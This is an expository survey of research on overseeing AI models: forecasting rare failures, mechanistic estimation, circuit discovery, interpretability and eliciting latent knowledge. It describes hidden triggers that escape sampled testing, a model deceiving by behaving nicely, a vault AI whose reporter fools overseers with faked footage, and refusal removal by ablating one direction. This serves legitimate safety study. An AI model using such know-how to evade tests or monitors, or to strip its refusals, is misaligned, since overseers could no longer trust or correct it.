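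When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of settings, their typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ten. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. They could check forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they sampled, and they expect the method to extend to billions of queries.

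The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test queries already belong to the tail. A hidden trigger breaks the second assumption. Two models could have identical elicitation probabilities on every ordinary query, but one of them misbehaves when a query contains a certain code. If no test query contains the code, both models have the same ten worst queries and therefore the same forecasts.

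Another approach, called *importance sampling*, is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activity. Suppose the unsafe version answers a certain question harmfully in 250 of 500 tries, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the real model. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 tries, an estimated rate of one in 10,000. By comparison, 500 tries on the real model with no failures would only have shown that the rate was below 0.6%. But the estimate misses harmful answers that the unsafe version never gives, and the method treats one query at a time.

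*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method that divides a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be divided into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and a few thousand runs can give a fair estimate of every step. The method requires a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to failing, so it doesn't work for a trigger that responds only to one exact code, which has no intermediate steps.

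### What the weights change

So far the limit has been statistical, because the overseer has too few runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the problem so that the limit is no longer statistical. In *low probability estimation*, the overseer is given a model M, a distribution of inputs, and a formal test C that returns 1 if an output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The overseer must then estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn at random from the distribution.

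With all three specified, the failure rate is mathematically determined, like the number of primes below a trillion. An overseer with unlimited compute could find it by running the model on every possible input and adding up the probabilities of those that fail. Nobody can do this in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) allows about 10^150 prompts of 32 tokens. The evidence is enough to determine the rate, so the limit is computational. The exhaustive search would only require a copy of the model to query, but having the weights might allow a much shorter calculation.

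More compute can't reveal the distribution of inputs a model will receive in use, and records of past use help only if future use resembles them. A precise failure rate can be badly misleading if it was estimated for the wrong distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models use extreme amounts of resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution.

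In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester can put new dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model may notice that the details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising whatever the tester can't know, such as the name of the president. Almost all of the articles will look wrong, but a few may convince the model. With a method that can detect a tiny failure rate across the whole collection, the tester doesn't need to find those few, and developers can train the model to lower the rate. Someone still has to come up with a collection that includes convincing cases.

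ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers building the formal test C from AI models that investigate each output at length. The estimate then measures how often C would raise an alarm, so if a model can fool C, the estimate will understate its failure rate. ARC treats this as a separate problem.

### A lock that almost never opens

A combination lock shows why it's hard even to say whether an estimate is good. The lock takes a six-digit code, so there are a million possible codes, and either exactly one of them opens it or none does. We want to estimate the share of codes that open it.

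Suppose a lock has a million possible codes and only one opens it. Someone who tries 1,000 codes at random has a 99.9% chance of finding none that work, and would then estimate the share of working codes as zero. Someone else guesses zero without touching the lock. Both estimates are off by only one in a million, which looks extremely accurate. But both people would give the same estimate for a lock that never opens, and we wanted to distinguish the two locks.

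The person who guesses zero even has the lower average error. In the rare case that one of the 1,000 codes works, the person who samples reports a share of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. With n samples and a true probability p, sampling has a mean squared error of about p/n and guessing zero has one of p², so sampling is worse whenever p is below 1/n. A useful comparison has to measure errors relative to the size of the probability, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a family of scoring rules for this.

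We can work out how often the lock opens by taking it apart, without trying any codes. The bolt moves only if a notch on each of the six wheels lines up with it, so we inspect the ten positions on each wheel, 60 in all. If every wheel has exactly one notch, the lock opens on one code in a million. If any wheel has no notch, it never opens. Similarly, *mechanistic estimation* predicts a network's behaviour from the structure of its weights instead of from sampled runs.

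ARC has a similar example in which a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the chance of all three is 10^−18. A few million samples are enough to roughly estimate each probability, but seeing all three conditions together would take about 10^18. The method depends on knowing how the conditions are related, because if they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

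### First results on small language models

Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested low probability estimation on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens, and a "catastrophe" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular word, such as "tree". Each method could use about as much compute as 100,000 runs of the model. The true probabilities, which they measured with a billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

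Their best method for using the model's internals records the activity in its last hidden layer on n inputs and splits each record into two parts. It assumes the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 100,000 real records into 10 billion artificial ones. Sorting keeps the computation manageable.

It beat plain sampling, which did little better than guessing a constant. But two kinds of importance sampling, which looked for inputs that make the chosen token more likely, did better still. Hilton acknowledges this, and also that the line between methods that search over inputs and the other group isn't sharp. The importance sampling used gradients, which depend on the weights, and the first method used only the last layer.

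Hilton still expects searching over inputs to fail in the worst case. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that a hash function such as SHA-256 turns into a long string of zeros, no feasible search will find one. But someone who examined the weights might see the check for zeros.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has stated its hope for mechanistic estimation as a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is roughly that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a mechanistic method can estimate it at least as well in the same time, given the right advice about the model's structure.

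The full version concerns a network with two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For a given c, the task is to estimate the average output over all x. ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has a piece of advice no longer than a constant times the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance ε:

1. The estimator takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
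2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. The estimator is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be as accurate as an average over 10,000 samples. The contexts prevent the advice from containing the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. When c is 100 bits long, there are 2^100 averages, far too many to write down.

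"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026 by one of its researchers, explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an estimator runs a network on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no structural reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere may count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0. This is meant to protect against a model that behaves well on every input the overseer tries but badly on others.

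ARC uses an example to explain why such a method might keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. ARC argues that so large a gap can't be an accident and must have a cause in the circuit's structure. For instance, the output may depend on only ten of the bits, with the circuit outputting 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then identifies the ten bits, and the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations, which takes about a tenth as many runs as sampling and gives the exact answer.

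In this example, the structure makes the estimator faster than sampling. ARC expects the same for trained networks because they are highly structured, so it aims only to match sampling in the worst case.

The advice could also reveal a trigger that someone has obfuscated, so that the estimator can account for it. But the principle as stated is only that good advice exists. A second version, "train and explain", adds a procedure that monitors the network's training and produces the advice in at most a constant times the training time. ARC thinks avoiding catastrophe is well worth doubling the compute used for training.

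The estimator doesn't check whether the advice is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the procedure that writes the advice has access to the whole training process. Making the advice verifiable would require multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the size of the network's weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. An overseer who receives a finished model without its training record would therefore have little reason to trust the accompanying advice.

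### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

Nobody can yet prove or refute the matching sampling principle as a whole, because "mechanistic" is undefined. A related claim, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, is stated in fully formal terms. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) describes it as a way to measure the limits of methods that examine a model's internals.

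The conjecture is about random reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits without losing information. A circuit has the property in question if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and by chance about a thousand of them should produce outputs that do too. The probability that none does is around 10^−445, so if a circuit has the property anyway, one would expect there to be a reason.

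The conjecture states that some polynomial-time checker can recognise such reasons. Every circuit with the property must have a short explanation that the checker accepts, and at least 99% of random circuits must have none. The checker can therefore be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits, which is far more than the share that have the property, so the explanation doesn't have to be a proof.

Whether any input breaks the property is an NP question, and "no" answers to such questions have no known short certificates. If every "no" answer had one, the conjecture would be true, because the checker could be given it. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, so a refutation is probably hard to find.

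Dunbar and Aaronson want to replace the circuits with neural networks. For this they need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as those of random reversible circuits are. They show that very wide random networks have this feature exactly when the function that each neuron applies isn't linear and averages to zero over inputs from a standard bell curve. The correlation between outputs then shrinks exponentially with depth. The function tanh qualifies. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not, because its average is positive. It qualifies if one subtracts about 0.4 from it. (The argument relies on an approximation that leaves out small effects of finite width.)

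In Dunbar and Aaronson's version, the rare property is that no input in some set makes all the outputs negative. They propose these networks as a test case, and whether the conjecture holds for them is unknown. If it's true, rare behaviour leaves signs that someone can check. If it's false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson would expect AI models to contain such circuits. Even if the conjecture is true, it wouldn't provide a way to find the explanations.

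### Beating sampling on random networks

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as ReLU to every number in the result. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

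Their algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its *cumulants*, without running the network. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input, calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, and gets the network's average output from the last layer. Tracking higher-order cumulants gives a better estimate but takes more compute.

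For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the new algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. They assume that ε² is at most on the order of 1/n², the depth is fixed, and the neurons apply polynomial functions.

The experiments used ReLU instead. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order were less efficient than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

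The experiment on rare failures changed the last step to output 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm used about as much compute as 5,695 samples. For events as rare as one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability, compared with 100% for guessing zero and about 1,000% for sampling. By the 3/n rule, 5,695 samples without a failure only show that the rate is below about one in 1,900. The algorithm was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

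This is good evidence that a computational limit can be much lower than sampling suggests. But a random network contains no triggers or plans, so the algorithm needed no advice. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the advice each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a lot, and the advice would have to identify them.

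Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, which they suggest may be because the estimates are reliable only for random networks. Even when the weights are random, making estimates for very deep or very narrow networks is an open problem. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks.

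ARC has started studying trained networks. In 2025 it was working on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. It worked out what the advice should contain and found that this fits within the permitted length, but it had only partly solved how to calculate the estimate from the advice.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* refers readers to three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. Matolcsi doubts that every surprising fact has a short explanation. One difficult case was the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about grids of +1 and −1. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it.

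Matolcsi worries more about facts that a model has picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. Nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president, so an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But it might then also include as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, and so fail to show when a model does this in order to deceive.

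ARC's answer changed after Matolcsi left. ARC had planned to accept some facts about the computation itself without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. By 2026 it intended to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and to accept only facts about the outside data, preferring the simplest set from which the model's performance follows. That set could include a simple fact like "Obama follows Barack", but it wouldn't include "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

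*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives another reason for treating data and model differently. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. So an overseer can use samples to estimate how often people ask for help with homework, but shouldn't rely on them to learn how the model responds. This seems reasonable for ordinary data, but less convincing when the inputs come from opponents or from other AI systems that training has also shaped.

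Another objection is that the search for explanations could put its effort in the wrong place. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour, and never reach the parts that matter for deception. In 2025 Matolcsi knew of no plan for directing the search.

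ARC now thinks it can avoid most of this problem. It hopes to use one piece of advice that helps answer typical questions about the model, instead of a separate explanation for each behaviour. For a model with a trillion parameters, the advice would be about the same size. It would leave out unimportant details, which the estimator would handle by calculating for longer. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to include.

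The advice also has to grow along with the model from the start of training, long before anyone knows which failures they will want to ask about. A company may instead start with a model it trained years earlier, when nobody was recording advice. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

The replies make ARC's claims more definite and so easier to test, but they are not evidence that anyone can find the explanations. In an earlier article, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC itself called finding them a natural candidate for the main technical risk. According to the 2026 account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice, and continued failure to produce good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

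## What a network's weights reveal about how it works

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not people can read them, whereas researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* want explanations that people can read. They study a network's weights and its activity on chosen inputs to work out which algorithm it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these researchers have better access to what they study than other scientists do. They know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can change any internal value, but they still don't understand the system.

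Asking how a network works can mean asking what it does, which of its parts produce a certain behaviour, or what its internal states stand for. The weights determine what the network does, although nobody can run a large network on every input. To identify the parts that produce a behaviour, we have to decide what counts as an answer, and even when the question is precise, answering it can take too much computation. What the internal states stand for also depends on the world outside the network, so finding out requires data as well as weights.

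### Searching for a circuit

In interpretability, a *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons. A circuit is *sufficient* for a behaviour if the network still shows that behaviour with all other neurons switched off. The whole network is always sufficient, so researchers look for small circuits. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets of ten, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about eight million years.

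Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this in multilayer perceptrons. They considered each question for one given input and for all possible inputs:

| Question about the network | For one input | For all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the network's answer? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
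| Can switching off at most u neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Can we find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't lose? | polynomial time | open |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard as those. Running a proposed small circuit once is enough to check that it works on a single input. Asking whether some small circuit works on every input has the same form as a debate with one statement and one reply, in which one side proposes a circuit and the other looks for an input where it fails. Questions of this form belong to the class Σ₂, which is probably larger than NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour on a test set often fail on other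 inputs.

If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the NP-hard problems in every case. Under similar assumptions, finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Looser approximations may still be possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that approximates the smallest circuit, and sometimes finds it, faster than a naive search.

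The problem in the last row is easy to solve for a single input. We switch off neurons one at a time, in any order, until the answer changes, and switch the last one back on. This leaves a sufficient circuit and identifies one neuron the circuit needs to keep that answer. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs, but hundreds of the remaining neurons may be superfluous. A well-known automatic method removes one component at a time as long as the network's behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is suited to the easier problem and is unlikely to find the smallest circuits.

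### Do trained networks resemble the worst case?

Training may not produce the networks on which a fast search fails. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that the NP-complete problems can be translated into the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, which existing programs often handle well in practice.

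Later evidence is more encouraging, at least for larger components and simple tasks. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) studied seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They looked for small sets of *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text. To test a set, they ran a model on two prompts with different answers, such as questions about the capitals of two countries. They copied the set's outputs from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

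Researchers made 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", where "enough" meant that the test succeeded more often than a stated threshold. They confirmed 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, although there were up to 10^26 possible sets of heads. They didn't have to test every set because a single successful one proves such a claim, and a heuristic search suggested which sets to try.

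Proving that no smaller set of heads is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. Checking all pairs of heads in a model took about 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, or roughly two per pair. Of the models tested, the one with the most heads has 165,600 pairs, about 32 million sets of three, and 4.5 billion sets of four, so checking larger sets soon takes too much compute. It may therefore be feasible to find a small circuit but not to prove that it is the smallest.

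### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A correct explanation of a network should help to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 very small language models that they had trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy. It consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates accuracy, and a record of that calculation for the model's weights. The length of the proof is essentially the amount of computation the calculation takes.

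Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. Shorter proofs use facts about how the models work. Each model has one attention head. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number and copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

In the model's calculation, one path determines which numbers get attention, another copies them, and a third carries the last number directly to the output. From this, Gross and colleagues prove that the model is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values, rather than the fourth power. Even shorter proofs are possible because attention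 depends almost entirely on the size of a number. These proofs group many cases together and use worst-case bounds for everything the explanation leaves out.

| What the proof uses | Estimated operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the outputs on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| The division into three paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Details of how the paths work | 2^21 | 70.2% |

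The first step makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the bound by 25 points. The models' actual accuracy is the same in every row, so the limit is computational. However, a 70% guarantee is of little use to a developer who needs to rule out rare failures.

Most of the loss comes from small effects that the explanation leaves out. If 10,000 such effects have size 1 and unrelated signs, their sum is usually around 100. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a sum of 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's matrices separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable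 reason why such errors don't accumulate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. Even if the conjecture is true, proofs could still fail, because a proof also has to cover the noise around the algorithm. Mechanistic estimation avoids this problem by aiming for an accurate estimate without a guarantee.

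Researchers can still use the proofs to grade explanations. Some proofs summarise a model's attention by a single pattern, and these gave better bounds for models where that pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long. These results all come from one-layer models on a toy task, and it is unknown how well they carry over to larger models.

### Two explanations of one small network

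Several incompatible explanations can be correct by the same test. For example, take a network with two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1. It should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and it has four hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Active when | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at least one input is 1 | +1 |
| 2 | both inputs are 1 | −1 |
| 3 | only a is 1 | +1 |
| 4 | only b is 1 | +1 |

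The network outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Of the 16 subsets of these neurons, six give the right output on all four possible inputs. Two of the six contain only two neurons each. One pair, neurons 1 and 2, computes "at least one, but not both", and the other, neurons 3 and 4, computes "only a, or only b". These two circuits are equally small and accurate, but they share no neurons and use different algorithms.

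Researchers can look for a circuit first and then interpret it, or start with a possible algorithm and look for the neurons that carry it out. In this network, someone who started with "at least one, but not both" would find neurons 1 and 2 and consider the idea confirmed, and someone who started with the other algorithm would do the same with neurons 3 and 4. If researchers instead switch off one neuron at a time, only the loss of neuron 2 causes an error, because two 1s then produce an output of 1. But neurons 3 and 4 can do the whole task without neuron 2.

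More compute would only list all six circuits, and there are no more inputs to test, so we can't use this test to single out one explanation. Unlike an overseer who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, we know everything about this network. But two circuits fit the description "the smallest circuit that gives the right output", so we need to ask a more specific question.

The problem also occurs in large models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that different analysis methods can produce several distinct circuits for the same language model behaviour, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

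Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter test, in which an explanation must match the network's internal activity at every layer as well as its output. They argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation of this kind. In the example, the explanation would have to include all four neurons and the fact that the network computes the answer in two ways and adds the results. This resolves the ambiguity but makes the explanation longer. For a large network, an explanation that closely matched all the activity might be too long to use.

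### When any correct explanation will do

Adolfi and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a circuit is worth finding if it lets us describe a network briefly, predict its behaviour or control it. Either two-neuron circuit in the example is enough for prediction. But if an overseer tries to disable the behaviour by removing neurons 1 and 2, neurons 3 and 4 will still produce it. The overseer has to remove at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, for instance neurons 1 and 3. Finding the smallest such set is one of the NP-hard problems in the table above.

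Controlling a behaviour can also be easy. He et al. studied five models that refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. Removing one direction from each model's internal activity reduced the refusal rate to at most 1.4%. They needed only 120 to 200 runs per model to confirm that such a direction existed, and didn't have to show that it was the only one. Showing that no part of a model has a dangerous function is much harder, because one explanation of the model's good behaviour doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

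An overseer may not always need an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models work the same way, without first interpreting either. A developer might use such a method to check whether further training has changed how a model works.

### What experiments can establish

He and colleagues also give a general rule for which claims about a network's internal workings can be established by experiment. Suppose that a claim is true. Among all the mechanisms that would make it false, consider the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real one with the experiments available. D* is the average amount of information that each experiment gives about which of the two is real, if the researcher chooses the experiments as well as possible. If D* is 0, no number of experiments can establish the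 claim. If D* is above 0, a method that wrongly accepts false claims with probability at most α needs an average of at least

ln(1/α)/D* experiments.

One example uses two small networks with random elements. One network has feedback loops, while in the other signals only travel forward. If a researcher sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the outputs have the same distribution for both networks. D* is therefore 0 for any claim that is true of one network and false of the other. This limit is information-theoretic, so more compute can't remove it, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

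Real networks that behave alike can also differ inside. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, and all 30 were always right. The smallest set of units that carried the answer, as judged by the copying test with a threshold of 90%, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Access to the weights makes D* positive for many claims, but establishing them can still take many experiments. Consider the claim that some pair of heads passes the copying test more than 90% of the time, and suppose that only one pair does and that α is 5%. If that pair's true rate is 99%, the formula gives a minimum of about 42 interventions. At 91% the minimum is about 5,200, and at 90.1% it is about 540,000. When the rate is close to the threshold, a gap one-tenth as large requires about 100 times as many interventions.

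Researchers usually test each candidate set of heads on a fixed batch of prompts and compare its success rate with the threshold. When a claim was false because even the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. This statistical limit remains even when the weights are public, but a researcher who can generate more prompts can overcome it with compute.

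### Labels for probes

Researchers need examples from outside a network to find out what its internal states stand for. They can find the neurons that respond to a concept by running the network on inputs that contain the concept and inputs that don't. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding these neurons takes only polynomial time, but someone has to supply the inputs.

A *probe* is a small model trained on labelled examples to predict a label from a network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, adds up the activity with learned weights and compares the sum with a cutoff. If the activity consists of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 4,000 labelled sentences, it can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so researchers have to test it on sentences it hasn't seen. A more complex probe can find more complicated patterns, but it generally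 needs more labels. It may also compute the concept from other information in the activity, even if the network never does.

More labels don't help if they all have the same flaw. If every sentence about tennis in the data also mentions Wimbledon, and no other sentence does, the probe may have learned to detect either one. The researcher needs sentences that are about tennis but don't mention Wimbledon, or that mention Wimbledon but aren't about tennis. This problem is especially serious when researchers try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity.

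### Dictionaries without labels

A *sparse autoencoder* learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each of the network's internal states as a sum of a few of them. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to guess what it stands for, which might be tennis or algebraic geometry. But two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and a broad feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

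Even a fixed dictionary can leave the description of a state ambiguous. Suppose a dictionary contains a step east, a step north and a diagonal step that combines the two. Two steps east and one north lead to the same point as one step east and one diagonal. Both descriptions of that point are exact, and each uses two features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, the states always have a second, equally accurate description that uses different features for some inputs.

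They also show that the ambiguity nearly disappears when the autoencoder reproduces the internal states accurately, the data covers those states densely, features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and features occur in varied combinations. Collecting more data improves coverage, but it doesn't separate features that always occur together. Nelson and colleagues changed the design of a standard autoencoder to meet these conditions better, and its results became more accurate and more consistent between training runs. Consistency is necessary for the features to be the ones the network really uses, but it doesn't prove that they are.

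Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's internal states are sums of a few basic features. They prove that, under this assumption and with a suitable number of features allowed per description, even a dictionary that is too small approximately recovers some of these features, starting with the most common in the training data. Larger dictionaries recover more of them. Different data should lead to different dictionaries, but features that are common in both datasets should appear in both dictionaries.

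Tests of these predictions used sparse autoencoders to learn dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between 26% and 59% of features matched between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for an older method. These results suggest that many of the features sparse autoencoders find are stable, but that a large share still depends on the training data.

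Dictionaries recover common features first, which is bad for oversight because a hidden trigger may involve a feature that is almost never active. If one text in ten million activates a feature, a billion texts contain only about 100 examples, and a small dictionary will use its space for more common features. More compute can help by allowing more text and a larger dictionary, but if no text in the data activates the feature, a dictionary of any size will miss it. Peng and colleagues also note that a dictionary can't separate two features that always occur together. A researcher with the weights can run the model on texts that contain one without the other, but first has to suspect that there are two features.

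## Getting a model to report what it knows

A probe needs labelled examples, but often nobody can label the beliefs an overseer would most like to read. A model's *latent knowledge* is what it knows about facts that its overseer can't observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how developers could train a model to report such facts honestly. Its main example is a diamond in a guarded vault.

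### The guarded diamond

An AI system operates the vault's doors, locks and other machinery. One part of it, the *predictor*, uses the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some protect the diamond, but others might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage after such a plan, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity.

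Developers could therefore add a *reporter*, which reads that internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope that it also answers correctly in harder cases. But two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. An honest reporter translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the footage and the actions.

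| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What people conclude | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody comes near the vault | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no | no |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens, and the tape shows | no | no | no | no |
| A thief replaces the camera's picture with a flawless fake | no | yes | no | yes |

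People can label cases like the top three reliably. Both reporters match those labels perfectly, so a million more such cases, or any amount of extra compute for fitting the labels, would not distinguish them. This limit is information-theoretic. The reporters differ only on the bottom row, which people label incorrectly. If developers include cases like it, they will label them "yes" and reward the evaluation simulator.

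Testing the finished reporter doesn't show whether it reports what the model knows, either. If it answers "yes" when the footage looks fine, either the diamond is there or the reporter is an evaluation simulator.

### A weather reporter and its evaluator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a mathematical problem using *causal influence diagrams*, networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include chance events, the AI's decision, and the score that training rewards. Arrows into the decision show what the AI can observe.

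In the main example, an AI receives reports of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The reports don't mention sunshine, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can use them to guess whether the sun shone. The developers don't observe sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score. They can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

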